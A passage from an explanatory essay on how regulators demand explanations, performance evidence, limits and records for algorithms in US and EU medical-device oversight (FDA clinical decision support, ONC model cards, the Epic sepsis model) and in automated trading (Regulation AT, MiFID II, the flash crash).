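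The best argument for calling the revision a sensible clarification is that doctors already rely on evidence they haven't checked themselves. They trust the trials behind a drug label and the research that gave two points for being over 75 in the stroke table. Requiring that a doctor be able to trace the weight of all 60 inputs would hold software to a stricter standard than most other medical evidence. Doctors are also more likely to read a short explanation, and the guidance now advises developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid information overload.

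The opposing argument is that developers may now be able to satisfy the criterion with general documentation. The FDA reviewed the drug label, and other researchers have tested the stroke table on their own patients, but a developer's summary of its own validation study may have had no outside check. If that summary is enough, an opaque model can avoid device review on the grounds that doctors will check its advice, even though they have little to check it with.

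The mammogram example counts against this second reading, because general documentation was not enough there. But the guidance isn't binding, and developers apply it to their own products. A developer could show a doctor a few plausible factors and conclude that it had met the criterion, and the FDA might never check. Both readings also assume that doctors will use the information to catch bad advice, and only experiments can show whether they do.

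### Labels for predictive tools in health records

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, had created a more direct duty. ONC certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

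In January 2024, ONC (2024) published HTI-1, a rule that set new requirements for decision support in certified software. From January 2025, software that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users access to 31 "source attributes" (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). People often call a list of this kind a model card. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. These requirements applied whether or not the FDA considered a tool a device.

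The label overlapped with the disclosures that the FDA recommends under the fourth criterion, but neither covered everything in the other:

| Information | HTI-1 label | FDA's fourth criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Who built the tool and who paid for it | Yes | Not listed |
| Intended use and patients | Yes | Yes |
| Training data and validation results | Yes | Yes |
| Plans for maintenance and monitoring | Yes | Not listed |
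| What was relevant about this patient | No | Yes |

In December 2025 the office, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed another rule, HTI-5, to "fully remove" the model card requirements (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the office argued that nobody had shown the cards to be clinically useful and also cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

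ONC issued the final rule on 26 October 2026. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that it was much less sweeping than the proposal. The office had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed only 14. It still removed the model card requirement, effective 28 December 2026. Of the cases covered so far, this is the clearest example of a regulator dropping an explanation duty.

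Nonalgorithmic reports the office's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. A large majority of commenters on the model cards opposed removing them. Some replied that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. This is a strong reply, because a committee choosing between two sepsis alerts can use a description of the training data, even though a doctor on a night shift has no use for one.

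The two safeguards the office named are only partial replacements. The FDA does not review software that meets the Cures Act criteria, and in January it had widened the range of products it leaves alone. Developers of exempt software should still disclose much of what was on the label, but they don't have to tell a hospital who paid for a tool or how they will monitor it. The discrimination rule doesn't help with a score that is equally wrong for everyone, and a hospital will find it hard to show that a score is biased without knowing its inputs and training data.

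The office did not replace the label with outcome monitoring either. The same rule removes the requirement for developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), this also ends federal certification checks on how developers watch for a decline in a model's performance. The FDA's rules still apply to tools that are devices, but monitoring other predictive tools is now largely up to the hospital.

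Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the 31 attributes in their contracts and to ask for them again whenever a developer updates a model. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power.

The essay also advises hospitals to record how often staff overrule a tool, and cites a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and clinicians approved more than half of the rest, raising the total to 84%. The software may have been wrong about the requests that clinicians approved, or it may have passed uncertain cases to people. Finding out would require checking whether the patients needed the treatments.

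## Performance evidence and monitoring for medical AI

When the FDA reviews software as a medical device, it doesn't require the developer to explain why a model gave a particular patient a particular result. Device law never contained such a requirement, so the FDA had none to drop. The agency regulates these models by their performance, mostly using evidence gathered before they go on sale.

### From intended use to label

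Suppose a company has software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head and moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's queue. An FDA review mainly covers four things:

1. The intended use. The company states which patients and scans the software is for, who sees the result and what that person does with it.
2. A comparison with an earlier device. The company picks a product already on the market and argues that its own is "substantially equivalent".
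3. Accuracy on test data. The company runs the software on stored scans for which radiologists have already agreed on the right answer.
4. The label. The company tells buyers what the software is for, how it performed and where it shouldn't be used.

A device's intended use and level of risk determine the type of review (American Hospital Association, *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). The most common route, 510(k), uses the comparison in step 2. A new type of device with low or moderate risk goes through the De Novo route, and later products can then be compared with it. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. Of the 950 AI devices in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, 924 came through 510(k), 22 through De Novo and 4 through premarket approval.

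Under 510(k), a neural network can count as equivalent to an older program with hand-written rules if it does the same job about as safely and effectively. The public documents for 158 of the 1,016 AI devices authorised by December 2024 contained no detail about the AI.

The share of the software's flags that are right depends on how common bleeding is, so it can be much lower in a hospital than in the accuracy test. Suppose the company tests the software on 300 scans, half of them with bleeding. The software flags 138 of the 150 scans with bleeding, a sensitivity of 92%, and wrongly flags 12 of the 150 clear ones, so 92% of its flags are right. In an emergency department where only 5% of scans show bleeding, the same software would flag 46 of the 50 bleeds in every 1,000 scans, along with 76 clear scans, so only 38% of its flags would be right. A reviewer can work this out in advance, provided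 that the hospital's scans otherwise resemble those in the test. But the test can't show whether radiologists respond faster because of the flags, or whether patients do better.

### How many devices have stronger evidence

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. None used generative AI. The list isn't complete, because the FDA compiles it by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries.

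*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined every AI device authorised up to 5 December 2025 and found registered trials for 34 of them, or 2.5%. Only three trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

The paper's title overstates what the researchers could know. They found trials mainly through registration numbers on the FDA's summary pages, so they would have missed any trial that a summary didn't cite. They linked only 3 of 1,059 radiology devices to a trial, whereas the radiology review, which was based on the submission summaries, found prospective testing for 33 of 717. They also describe the 34 trials as prospective, but their table lists four as retrospective.

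A better estimate of the share of devices with prospective evidence is about 5%. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, in which 8% of the clinical studies were prospective and 2% were randomised. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) analysed the same 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* and counted 505 with a reported clinical study. Together, these figures imply that about 40 devices had prospective evidence and about 10 had a randomised trial, or roughly 4% and 1% of the total.

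Not every device needs a trial. If software measures the volume of a heart chamber, comparing its measurements with an expert's on stored images is a reasonable test. The case for a trial is much stronger when the benefit depends on what a doctor does with the result. The radiology review found that only 56 of the 717 devices, or 8%, had been tested with a human user.

Abulibdeh and colleagues also argue that 510(k) lets gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next. This problem is more serious for patient benefit than for accuracy. A new AI product usually has its own accuracy test, but the company can compare it with an earlier product that was never shown to help patients.

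### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally needs a new clearance. This requirement suits a hip implant better than an AI model that engineers could improve every few months. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If a later change follows the plan, the manufacturer can release it without another application.

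In its December 2024 guidance on these plans for AI, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The company in the example might plan to refit its model to work on scans from two more brands of scanner. The protocol would set out where the new scans come from, how the engineers keep test scans separate from training scans, and which results the new version must achieve, such as a sensitivity of at least 92% on every brand with no more false alarms than before. If the new version fails, the company can't release it under the plan.

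The plan also limits what the company may change. It could cover new scanners, but not a new intended use such as diagnosing tumours. Within these limits, the FDA doesn't need to know why the refitted model gives more weight to one part of the image than the old one did. The plan relies instead on the limits themselves and on testing each new version before release.

A plan's strictness depends on its tests. With 200 bleeding scans, a measured sensitivity of 92% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a version slightly worse than the old one could easily pass. With 1,000 scans, the margin falls below two points. The company could also test ten versions on the same scans and release the top scorer, whose high score would partly reflect luck. Using new test data for each update would reduce this problem.

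Regulators are still working out what makes a good plan. *From Bench to Bedside* describes their shared principles for these plans as "by no means settled".

### Why incident reports miss a slow decline

Once a device is on sale, the FDA relies heavily on reports of adverse events. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions that would probably cause death or serious injury if they happened again. They usually have 30 days, or five if they must act quickly to prevent substantial harm to public health. Hospitals and importers also have reporting duties. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

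This works fairly well for a pump that stops or an implant that cracks, because someone can see that it broke and when. A model can get worse without any such event. If the bleeding software's sensitivity falls from 92% to 82% after a hospital changes its scanner settings, and the hospital sees 50 bleeds a month, the software will miss nine instead of four. Radiologists still read every scan eventually, so most of these patients may come to no harm, and each miss looks like the ones the label warned about. Somebody has to count misses over several months to notice the change.

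Babic and colleagues give a similar example with probabilities. If a device gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of having a disease, it may still be working properly, since one in five patients given that estimate should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are badly wrong, and no report about a single patient would reveal this.

They linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. About 91% of the reports were of malfunctions. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose meter, accounted for 594. (The paper also attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but this can't be right, because the four most-reported product types in its own table add up to 82%.)

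The reports were often of little use. None recorded where the event happened, and 73% didn't record whether the person reporting it was a health professional. Both reports of deaths concerned users of the glucose meter, and neither linked the death to the device. One "injury" followed a heart analysis that was wrongly negative because a human analyst made a mistake. The database also doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can turn the number of reports into an error rate.

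The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to add AI-specific fields to the report form, such as one for a mismatch between a model's training data and a hospital's patients. These fields would help once someone suspects a problem, but the hospital would still need a way to detect the mismatch.

### Recalls

Manufacturers also recall devices, which often means correcting the software while the device stays in use. Two studies have looked at whether AI devices with weak evidence are more likely to be recalled.

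*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events. Of the 182 events, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

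They were also 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead to hasty launches. Another possible reason is that large companies have more customers to notice faults and more staff to handle recalls.

Ren and colleagues studied how long devices stayed on the market before a recall. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices by August 2024. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one, but much of this difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for other features. For a typical radiology device that includes hardware, they estimated a first-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with widely overlapping margins of error. Since the two research teams looked at largely the same devices, their results don't independently confirm each other.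 A link between weak evidence and recalls is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

Recall rates differed more clearly between devices with and without hardware. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Hardware may fail more often, or people may notice its faults more readily than a model's mistakes. Recall data can't separate these explanations. Because a model's mistakes may go unnoticed, the low overall recall rate is weak evidence that AI devices are accurate.

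### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, which makes hospital record software, supplied the best-known example of a medical model that performed badly in use. The model estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals used it, though the FDA had not reviewed it. A comparison of its alerts with patients' outcomes revealed its poor performance.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on about 38,000 stays at the university's hospital. Sepsis developed in 7% of them. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all patients, figures that Abulibdeh and colleagues also cite. In every 1,000 stays, it would have sent about 180 alerts, about 22 of them for patients with sepsis, and missed about 44 other patients who had it.

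The researchers also found that, 63% of the time, the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported figures of 76% to 83%.

Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022 to rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to fit the new version to their own patients before using it. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so an alert based on that order gives her little new information. Outcome data showed that the original model performed poorly, but people had to know its inputs to identify this part of the reason.

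A second Michigan study, published in 2024, showed how much the result depends on which predictions are counted. Over patients' whole stays, the original model ranked them correctly 87% of the time. The figure was 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, when a warning is most useful. A hospital that monitored only the first figure would have thought the model was working well.

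The first study needed thousands of patient records, an agreed definition of sepsis and researchers with time to do the work. No rule required anyone to do it, and many smaller hospitals could not have.

### The FDA looks for a way to monitor

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The agency acknowledged in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that many devices are evaluated mainly with old data or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked which measures hospitals and companies use, where their data come from and what should trigger a closer look. It said it was not proposing any change in policy.

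More than 100 replies arrived, and MedTech Dive describes a split over who should do the monitoring. The manufacturers' association AdvaMed opposed "duplicative or prescriptive" new requirements and pointed to existing quality rules. Another trade group argued that models which don't change after release may need no monitoring. But the main reason to monitor these models is that patients and scanners change.

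The American Hospital Association wanted manufacturers to be responsible for monitoring. It said that hospitals struggle to find flaws in models they can't inspect, and that rural hospitals often lack the staff. It also suggested letting companies with detailed monitoring plans get several uses of a product cleared in one application. But it asked the FDA to exempt clinical decision support software from monitoring standards, arguing that clinicians review the software's recommendations themselves. If the FDA agreed, nobody outside the hospital would have to check this software's results, even though doctors may not have time to read its explanations.

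In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that also covers monitoring after release (FDA, 2026). The agency proposes to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The paper received more than 500 comments.

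The most concrete step came on 3 December 2026, when ECRI (2026), a non-profit patient safety organisation, announced that the FDA had contracted it to monitor AI devices in real use. A group of hospitals will provide 12 months of data, and ECRI will publish the results on public dashboards. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, notes that hospital recruitment runs until March 2027, so full results are probably more than a year away.

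ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no contract value when he described the project in November, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He also asked who in a hospital has the authority to switch off a device that isn't working. A dashboard doesn't determine who has that authority, and the announced plans don't appear to require anyone to act on the results.

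For now, American device regulation consists mostly of pre-release testing, with incident reporting as a backstop:

| Safeguard | What US device rules require in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Expected of nearly every AI device the FDA reviews, usually on stored cases |
| Preset limit | The intended use, and the bounds of any change control plan |
| Incident reporting | Required for deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them |
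| Outcome monitoring | No general duty to measure accuracy in use, though the FDA can order studies of particular devices |

The FDA could soon ask for more. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that manufacturers have a plan to monitor performance after release. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027. But guidance isn't binding, and a monitoring plan is of little use unless the manufacturer can obtain patients' eventual diagnoses.

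### Europe's stronger duties on paper

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires more after release. A manufacturer must first carry out a clinical evaluation, which gathers the evidence that a device is safe, performs as intended and benefits patients. Independent certification bodies check the evaluation for all but the lowest-risk software. The manufacturer must then collect data on the device throughout its life and use them to update the evaluation.

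The regulation also addresses gradual decline in a device's performance more directly than American law does. Its definition of an incident includes a "deterioration" in performance, and manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in incidents even if none is serious. This rule could apply if the bleeding-detection software began to miss nine bleeds a month instead of four. The manufacturer would still have to learn about the misses, usually by getting data from hospitals.

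Outsiders can see little of what manufacturers collect, so it is difficult to tell how well these duties work. They can see field safety notices, in which manufacturers tell users about problems and corrections. Ren and colleagues searched the websites of regulators in 18 European countries and found 179 separate notices about 39 of their 903 devices. They combined these with the American reports in MAUDE. Even so, 22 of the 43 devices that manufacturers later recalled had no matching report in either source, though some reports may have used a different product name.

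Europe has also certified generative AI as a medical device earlier. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that Prof. Valmed, a decision support tool that uses a language model to search medical guidelines and published research, became the first product of its kind to receive this European certification in 2025. The AI Act will add monitoring duties for many AI medical devices, but not before August 2028.

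## Trading algorithms, from source code to limits and records

A trading program's source code is the fullest explanation a supervisor can ask for. In December 2015 the CFTC, which regulates US trading in futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now), proposed letting its staff read trading firms' source code on request. It never adopted the plan. Supervisors of automated trading rely mainly on preset limits and on records that let investigators work out afterwards what happened.

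Trading moves faster than lending or medicine. A faulty trading program can lose hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone understands the first alert, while a bank waits years to learn whether its borrowers repay.

### The plan to open the code

The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), known as Regulation AT, proposed a combination of risk controls, "transparency measures" and other safeguards. All three commissioners voted to publish it. The proposal would have required many trading firms to register with the CFTC, test their programs, limit their orders and keep a repository of all the code they used, with a record of who had changed it, when and why.

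The main dispute was about who could open the source code repository. The proposal placed it under a record-keeping rule that lets any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department inspect a firm's records, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Issues Sweeping Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Automated Trading*. Until then the CFTC had needed a subpoena to see code, and the firm could challenge the subpoena. Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016) calls source code the foundation of an automated trader's business and usually its most valuable asset. Firms feared that hackers would steal it from government computers, and some thought the rule unconstitutional.

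Few of them objected to keeping the code. According to the CFTC's revised proposal of November 2016, the Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, accepted that firms should preserve their code and track changes to it. The association wanted the CFTC to keep using subpoenas to obtain the code.

As a compromise, the revision would have required staff to get a subpoena or a "special call" to examine code, and the commissioners would have had to vote to approve each one. The CFTC said staff wanted to examine code only after events such as a market disruption, not routinely. The revision also aimed to apply the strictest rules to no more than 120 firms and traders, according to Katten's *CFTC Approves Supplemental Proposal to Regulation AT*.

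The proposal passed by two votes to one. Giancarlo (2016), who voted against it, pointed out in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* that a special call would be no faster than a subpoena, since both needed a vote. But under a special call, the owner of the code could no longer contest the scope or timing of the request. The proposal also did not stop market oversight staff from passing the code to enforcement staff. Giancarlo cited the theft of 21.5 million personnel records from another federal agency and suggested that staff read code only at the firm's premises or on computers with no internet connection. The CFTC mentioned both as options but did not commit to either.

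According to Mondaq's *CFTC Approves Supplemental Proposal for Proposed Regulation AT*, the chairman, Timothy Massad, replied that the special call merely gave the CFTC the tools it already had for other traders. The CFTC added that it typically issues subpoenas when it suspects a violation, whereas a disruption may need explaining even if nobody broke the law. That is a fair reason for a second procedure, but not for denying firms a hearing. An outside official could have settled disputes over access, much as the EU's Court of Justice later required for trade secrets in credit scoring.

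### Withdrawal by three votes to two

On 25 June 2020 a Commission with different members withdrew Regulation AT. The majority specifically rejected three of its policies: registering firms that hold no customer money, obtaining source code without a subpoena, and prescribing particular risk controls. In his statement in the CFTC's notice, the new chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that the rule would have fixed in place a list of controls drawn up in 2015, even though trading volumes and computing power had grown enormously, and that exchanges understood the risks of electronic trading better than the regulator did. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the plan for source code "likely unconstitutional" and said firms and exchanges already had their own reasons to prevent costly failures.

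Neither dissenter defended the plan to give regulators access to source code. Dan Berkovitz conceded that parts of Regulation AT "may have been a bridge too far", and Rostin Behnam argued that the market's dislike of a few ideas was no reason to discard the rest. Both wanted to keep working on the risk controls. By 2020, then, the Commission was divided mainly over how detailed the limits on trading should be.

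The withdrawal also ended the proposed duty to preserve code, which even some opponents had accepted. The CFTC can still subpoena a firm's code, but this helps little if the firm has overwritten the version that caused the problem.

On the same day the CFTC proposed three Electronic Trading Risk Principles, which it adopted in December 2020. They require an exchange to:

1. have rules for its traders that prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading
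2. apply its own risk controls to every electronic order before it can trade
3. tell the CFTC promptly about any significant disruption to its platform, with the causes and the remedy

FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) notes that the proposal drew on extensive discussions with members of the FIA, the futures industry's trade association. The CFTC voted four to one to propose the principles, with Berkovitz in favour and Behnam against. Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal* points out that the principles bind exchanges but not trading firms.

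Behnam complained that three sentences had replaced more than six pages of rules and would change nothing. The CFTC's own analysis largely supports him, since the agency conceded that the exchanges' existing practices might already comply. Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020) lists some of those practices, including price bands, maximum order sizes, caps on the number of messages, and a switch that cancels a trader's open orders. The principles made such controls an explicit duty, but the exchanges already had many of them.

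Behnam's best example of what a more detailed rule could have done came from autumn 2019, when activity in one interest-rate future reportedly increased the volume of data tenfold. He argued that a cap on messages could have prevented the increase. The exchange raised its penalties for excessive messages and began to disconnect repeat offenders. Its response also supports Quintenz's position a little, because the exchange fixed the problem without an order from the CFTC, though only after it had happened.

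### What staff would have learned from the code

Source code describes how a program responds to data, so someone who wants to know why the program sent a particular order also needs the data. At a public meeting in June 2016, trading firms told the CFTC that when they investigate their own mistakes, they usually start with log files, which record what a program received and did. A participant from the trading firm Optiver said several things could trigger an unexpected order, including human action, market data, a changed setting and the code itself. The CFTC responded by adding log files to the records it wanted firms to keep, and it defined source code to include settings.

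The program's behaviour also depends on other traders. Suppose a program sells 100 contracts whenever the price falls by 1% within a minute. It does little harm alone, but if 50 firms run similar programs, one large sale can set off all of them, and together they sell 5,000 contracts. A supervisor who read any one program would find nothing wrong with it. Reading all 50 might reveal the danger, but the supervisor would still have to estimate how many would be running on a given day and how many buyers there would be.

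Several commenters doubted that the CFTC's staff could understand the code. Machine learning has strengthened this objection, because the written code may show only how a program learned its rule, as with the bank's credit model. The CFTC's broad definition might also have covered the learned weights, but few people could have worked out a trading strategy from them.

Code is much more useful for establishing intent. The campaign group Better Markets called the source-code provisions the most important part of Regulation AT and warned that without them regulators would have to reconstruct manipulative programs "from market data alone". A trader who cancels 95% of his orders may be manipulating the market or just updating his prices, and the order records may look much the same either way. In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing, which means placing orders to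 mislead others while intending to cancel them. The programmer who wrote his software testified that Coscia had wanted some of the orders to act like a decoy. This testimony shows that an explanation of what a program was for can settle a question about intent that a limit on order size can't, although prosecutors got it through an ordinary criminal case, so it doesn't show that the CFTC needed easier access.

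### Descriptions and labels in Europe

The European Union requires less than source code, but its supervisors can request information more routinely. Its main law on securities trading, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018, and Britain kept the same rules when it left the EU. Under Article 17, which *Authorisation and operating conditions for investment firms* reproduces, a supervisor may require a firm to describe the nature of its trading strategies, the parameters and limits on its systems, its main risk controls and its testing. The supervisor can require these descriptions regularly or whenever it chooses, and can ask for further information at any time. The article doesn't mention code, but its wording is broad enough that a request might include it.

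This is a duty to explain to an official how a system works in general, and it suits supervision quite well. A supervisor can understand a one-line description such as "Sells at a rate of 9% of recent volume, with no price limit," which may be more informative than 50,000 lines of code.

Germany added a way to trace orders to the algorithms that generated them. Its High-Frequency Trading Act took effect on 15 May 2013, and traders on the Frankfurt exchange have had to label their algorithms since 1 April 2014 (Deutsche Börse, *High-frequency trading*). Each algorithm needs its own identifier, which must appear on every message it generates, including changes and cancellations (FIA, *Regulating Automated Trading*). German supervisors can also demand details of a firm's algorithmic trading, and an exchange's supervisor can prohibit a strategy (Mondaq).

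The label is only a number, so it shows which program sent an order but not why. It still saves investigators from sorting through millions of messages to find the ones that belong together. *Algo flagging*, from the derivatives exchange Eurex, explains that it is hard to prove anyone intended a violation now that machines make the trades, and that the labels should help surveillance staff trace cause and effect. MiFID II later brought similar labels to the rest of the EU. They remain in use, and Eurex's *MiFID II/MiFIR order flagging requirements* (2026) announced changes to the system from 9 November 2026.

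### How good the descriptions are

Recent reviews suggest that the quality of firms' accounts of their own algorithms varies widely. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British markets, examined the yearly self-assessments of ten firms that trade with their own money. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that these documents had improved since 2018 and most firms kept complete inventories of their algorithms. Many inventories described each algorithm's intended behaviour and named its owner. But some firms had out-of-date policies, and some had skipped parts of the rules. Some firms that used other companies' algorithms poorly understood how those had been developed.

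Staff who should be able to question a description did not always understand it either. *General organisational requirements*, which sets out the detailed rules under Article 17, requires risk and compliance staff to have enough knowledge of the algorithms, and enough authority, to challenge the traders. The FCA found that weak technical knowledge limited what compliance staff could do at some of the ten firms.

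The FCA followed up with individual feedback and required formal assurances of progress from two firms. In response to a freedom of information request, it said it had made no further data requests since the review (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025). It replied within weeks of the review, so the absence of new requests doesn't show that it had lost interest.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national supervisors, found the more basic problem that firms disagree about what counts as one strategy. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) warns that some firms may treat trading in many products and markets as a single strategy, while others may claim to have thousands. A description of such a broad strategy is too vague to test, and no supervisor could read thousands of descriptions. Either practice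 makes it harder to find out which program caused a disturbance, even with labels on the orders.

In the briefing, ESMA also asks for more explanation in one respect. Compliance staff must have a general understanding of how their firm's algorithms work, and ESMA concludes that algorithms "should be explainable" and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. This is a mild demand, because a general understanding doesn't require anyone to trace an order through a neural network. ESMA (2026) also said when it published the briefing that it is non-binding. Where AI generates the signals that a trading program acts on, ESMA tells firms to account for the added risk when they set their limits.

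### One order through the checks

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010. The rule requires brokers to check stock orders before they reach an exchange. Previously, some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders to the exchange under the broker's name without any check.

Suppose a hedge fund's algorithm orders 5,000 shares at up to $50.20 each, a total of $251,000. The last trade was at $50. The rule tells the broker what kinds of check to run but leaves it to choose reasonable numbers, so the limits here are invented:

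| Check | The broker's limit | This order |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sender authorised? | Approved users only | Approved |
| May the fund trade this share? | Nothing on the restricted list | Not on the list |
| Is the price plausible? | Within 5% of the last trade | 0.4% above it |
| Is the order too large? | $2 million | $251,000 |
| Is it a duplicate? | Ten identical orders in a second | The first |
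| Is the fund within its credit limit? | $50 million of positions and open orders | $48.9 million before, $49.15 million after |

The order passes, and the broker's computer sends it on in a tiny fraction of a second. If the fund had asked for 500,000 shares by mistake, the order would have been worth $25.1 million and failed the size check.

A fault that repeats a reasonable order is harder to catch. Say the algorithm gets stuck and sends the same order once a second. Each order is small and correctly priced, and they are too far apart to trigger the check for duplicates. But four of them bring the fund's total to $49.9 million, and the fifth would exceed the cumulative limit of $50 million, so the broker blocks it. The fund ends up with three unwanted purchases worth $753,000. Without the cumulative limit, the broker might have let it buy all day.

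None of these checks requires knowing why the algorithm placed the order, but they do depend on someone setting sensible limits. If the broker had set the fund's credit limit at $5 billion to please a good customer, it would still run every check in the table, but the last one would stop almost nothing. The rule therefore requires brokers to control the limits themselves and review them regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

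ESMA's briefing addresses two ways around such limits. First, many systems give a warning that a trader can dismiss, which ESMA calls a soft block. ESMA recommends soft blocks, but firms must also have hard blocks that no trader can override alone. Second, an algorithm may split a large "parent" order into small "child" orders. If the firm checks only the child orders, a parent order a thousand times too large can pass, so ESMA expects firms to check the parent order and the running total as well.

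### Before and after the order

Pre-trade checks are one of several controls, and testing comes before them. EU rules require firms to test an algorithm before they use it and after every material change. ESMA thinks retraining a machine-learning component can count as a material change, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to one that nobody has tested. Firms must also check that their systems can handle twice the peak volume of the previous six months. The FCA found that the ten British firms introduced algorithms slowly, and that some began with small pilot trades that staff watched closely. But it thought some pre-launch simulations covered too few market conditions.

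The trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor a running algorithm in real time. If something goes wrong, the firm can use a kill switch to cancel the algorithm's open orders and block new ones. The switch can't undo completed trades, and more may go through while someone decides whether to use it.

Exchanges can also stop trading for everyone. In the US, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index during the day halts the whole stock market for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes it until the next morning. Individual shares have their own price bands. Halts give people time to find out what is going on, but they can also make it harder to work out what a security is worth. This happened to exchange-traded funds on 24 August 2015, when they accounted for most of the nearly 1,300 halts that US exchanges imposed on individual securities.

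The last layer of rules covers record-keeping. Article 17 requires high-frequency firms to store accurate, time-sequenced records of all their orders, including cancelled ones, and hand them over on request. The big US futures exchanges require traders with direct access to keep electronic audit trails for five years. In 2012, the SEC ordered a single database of share orders from all exchanges and brokers, called the consolidated audit trail. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020.

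### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the CFTC and the SEC published their account on 30 September.

They traced the trigger to a fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. Fast traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This increased the volume, so the program sold faster. If volume rose from 20,000 to 60,000 contracts a minute, the program's target would rise from 1,800 to 5,400, even if most of the extra trades were the same contracts changing hands. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts with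 programs that did consider price and time.

A preset limit ended the fall in futures prices, and it did not depend on anyone knowing about the 9% rule. At 2:45 p.m. the exchange's computers detected that further trades could move the price too far and automatically paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose.

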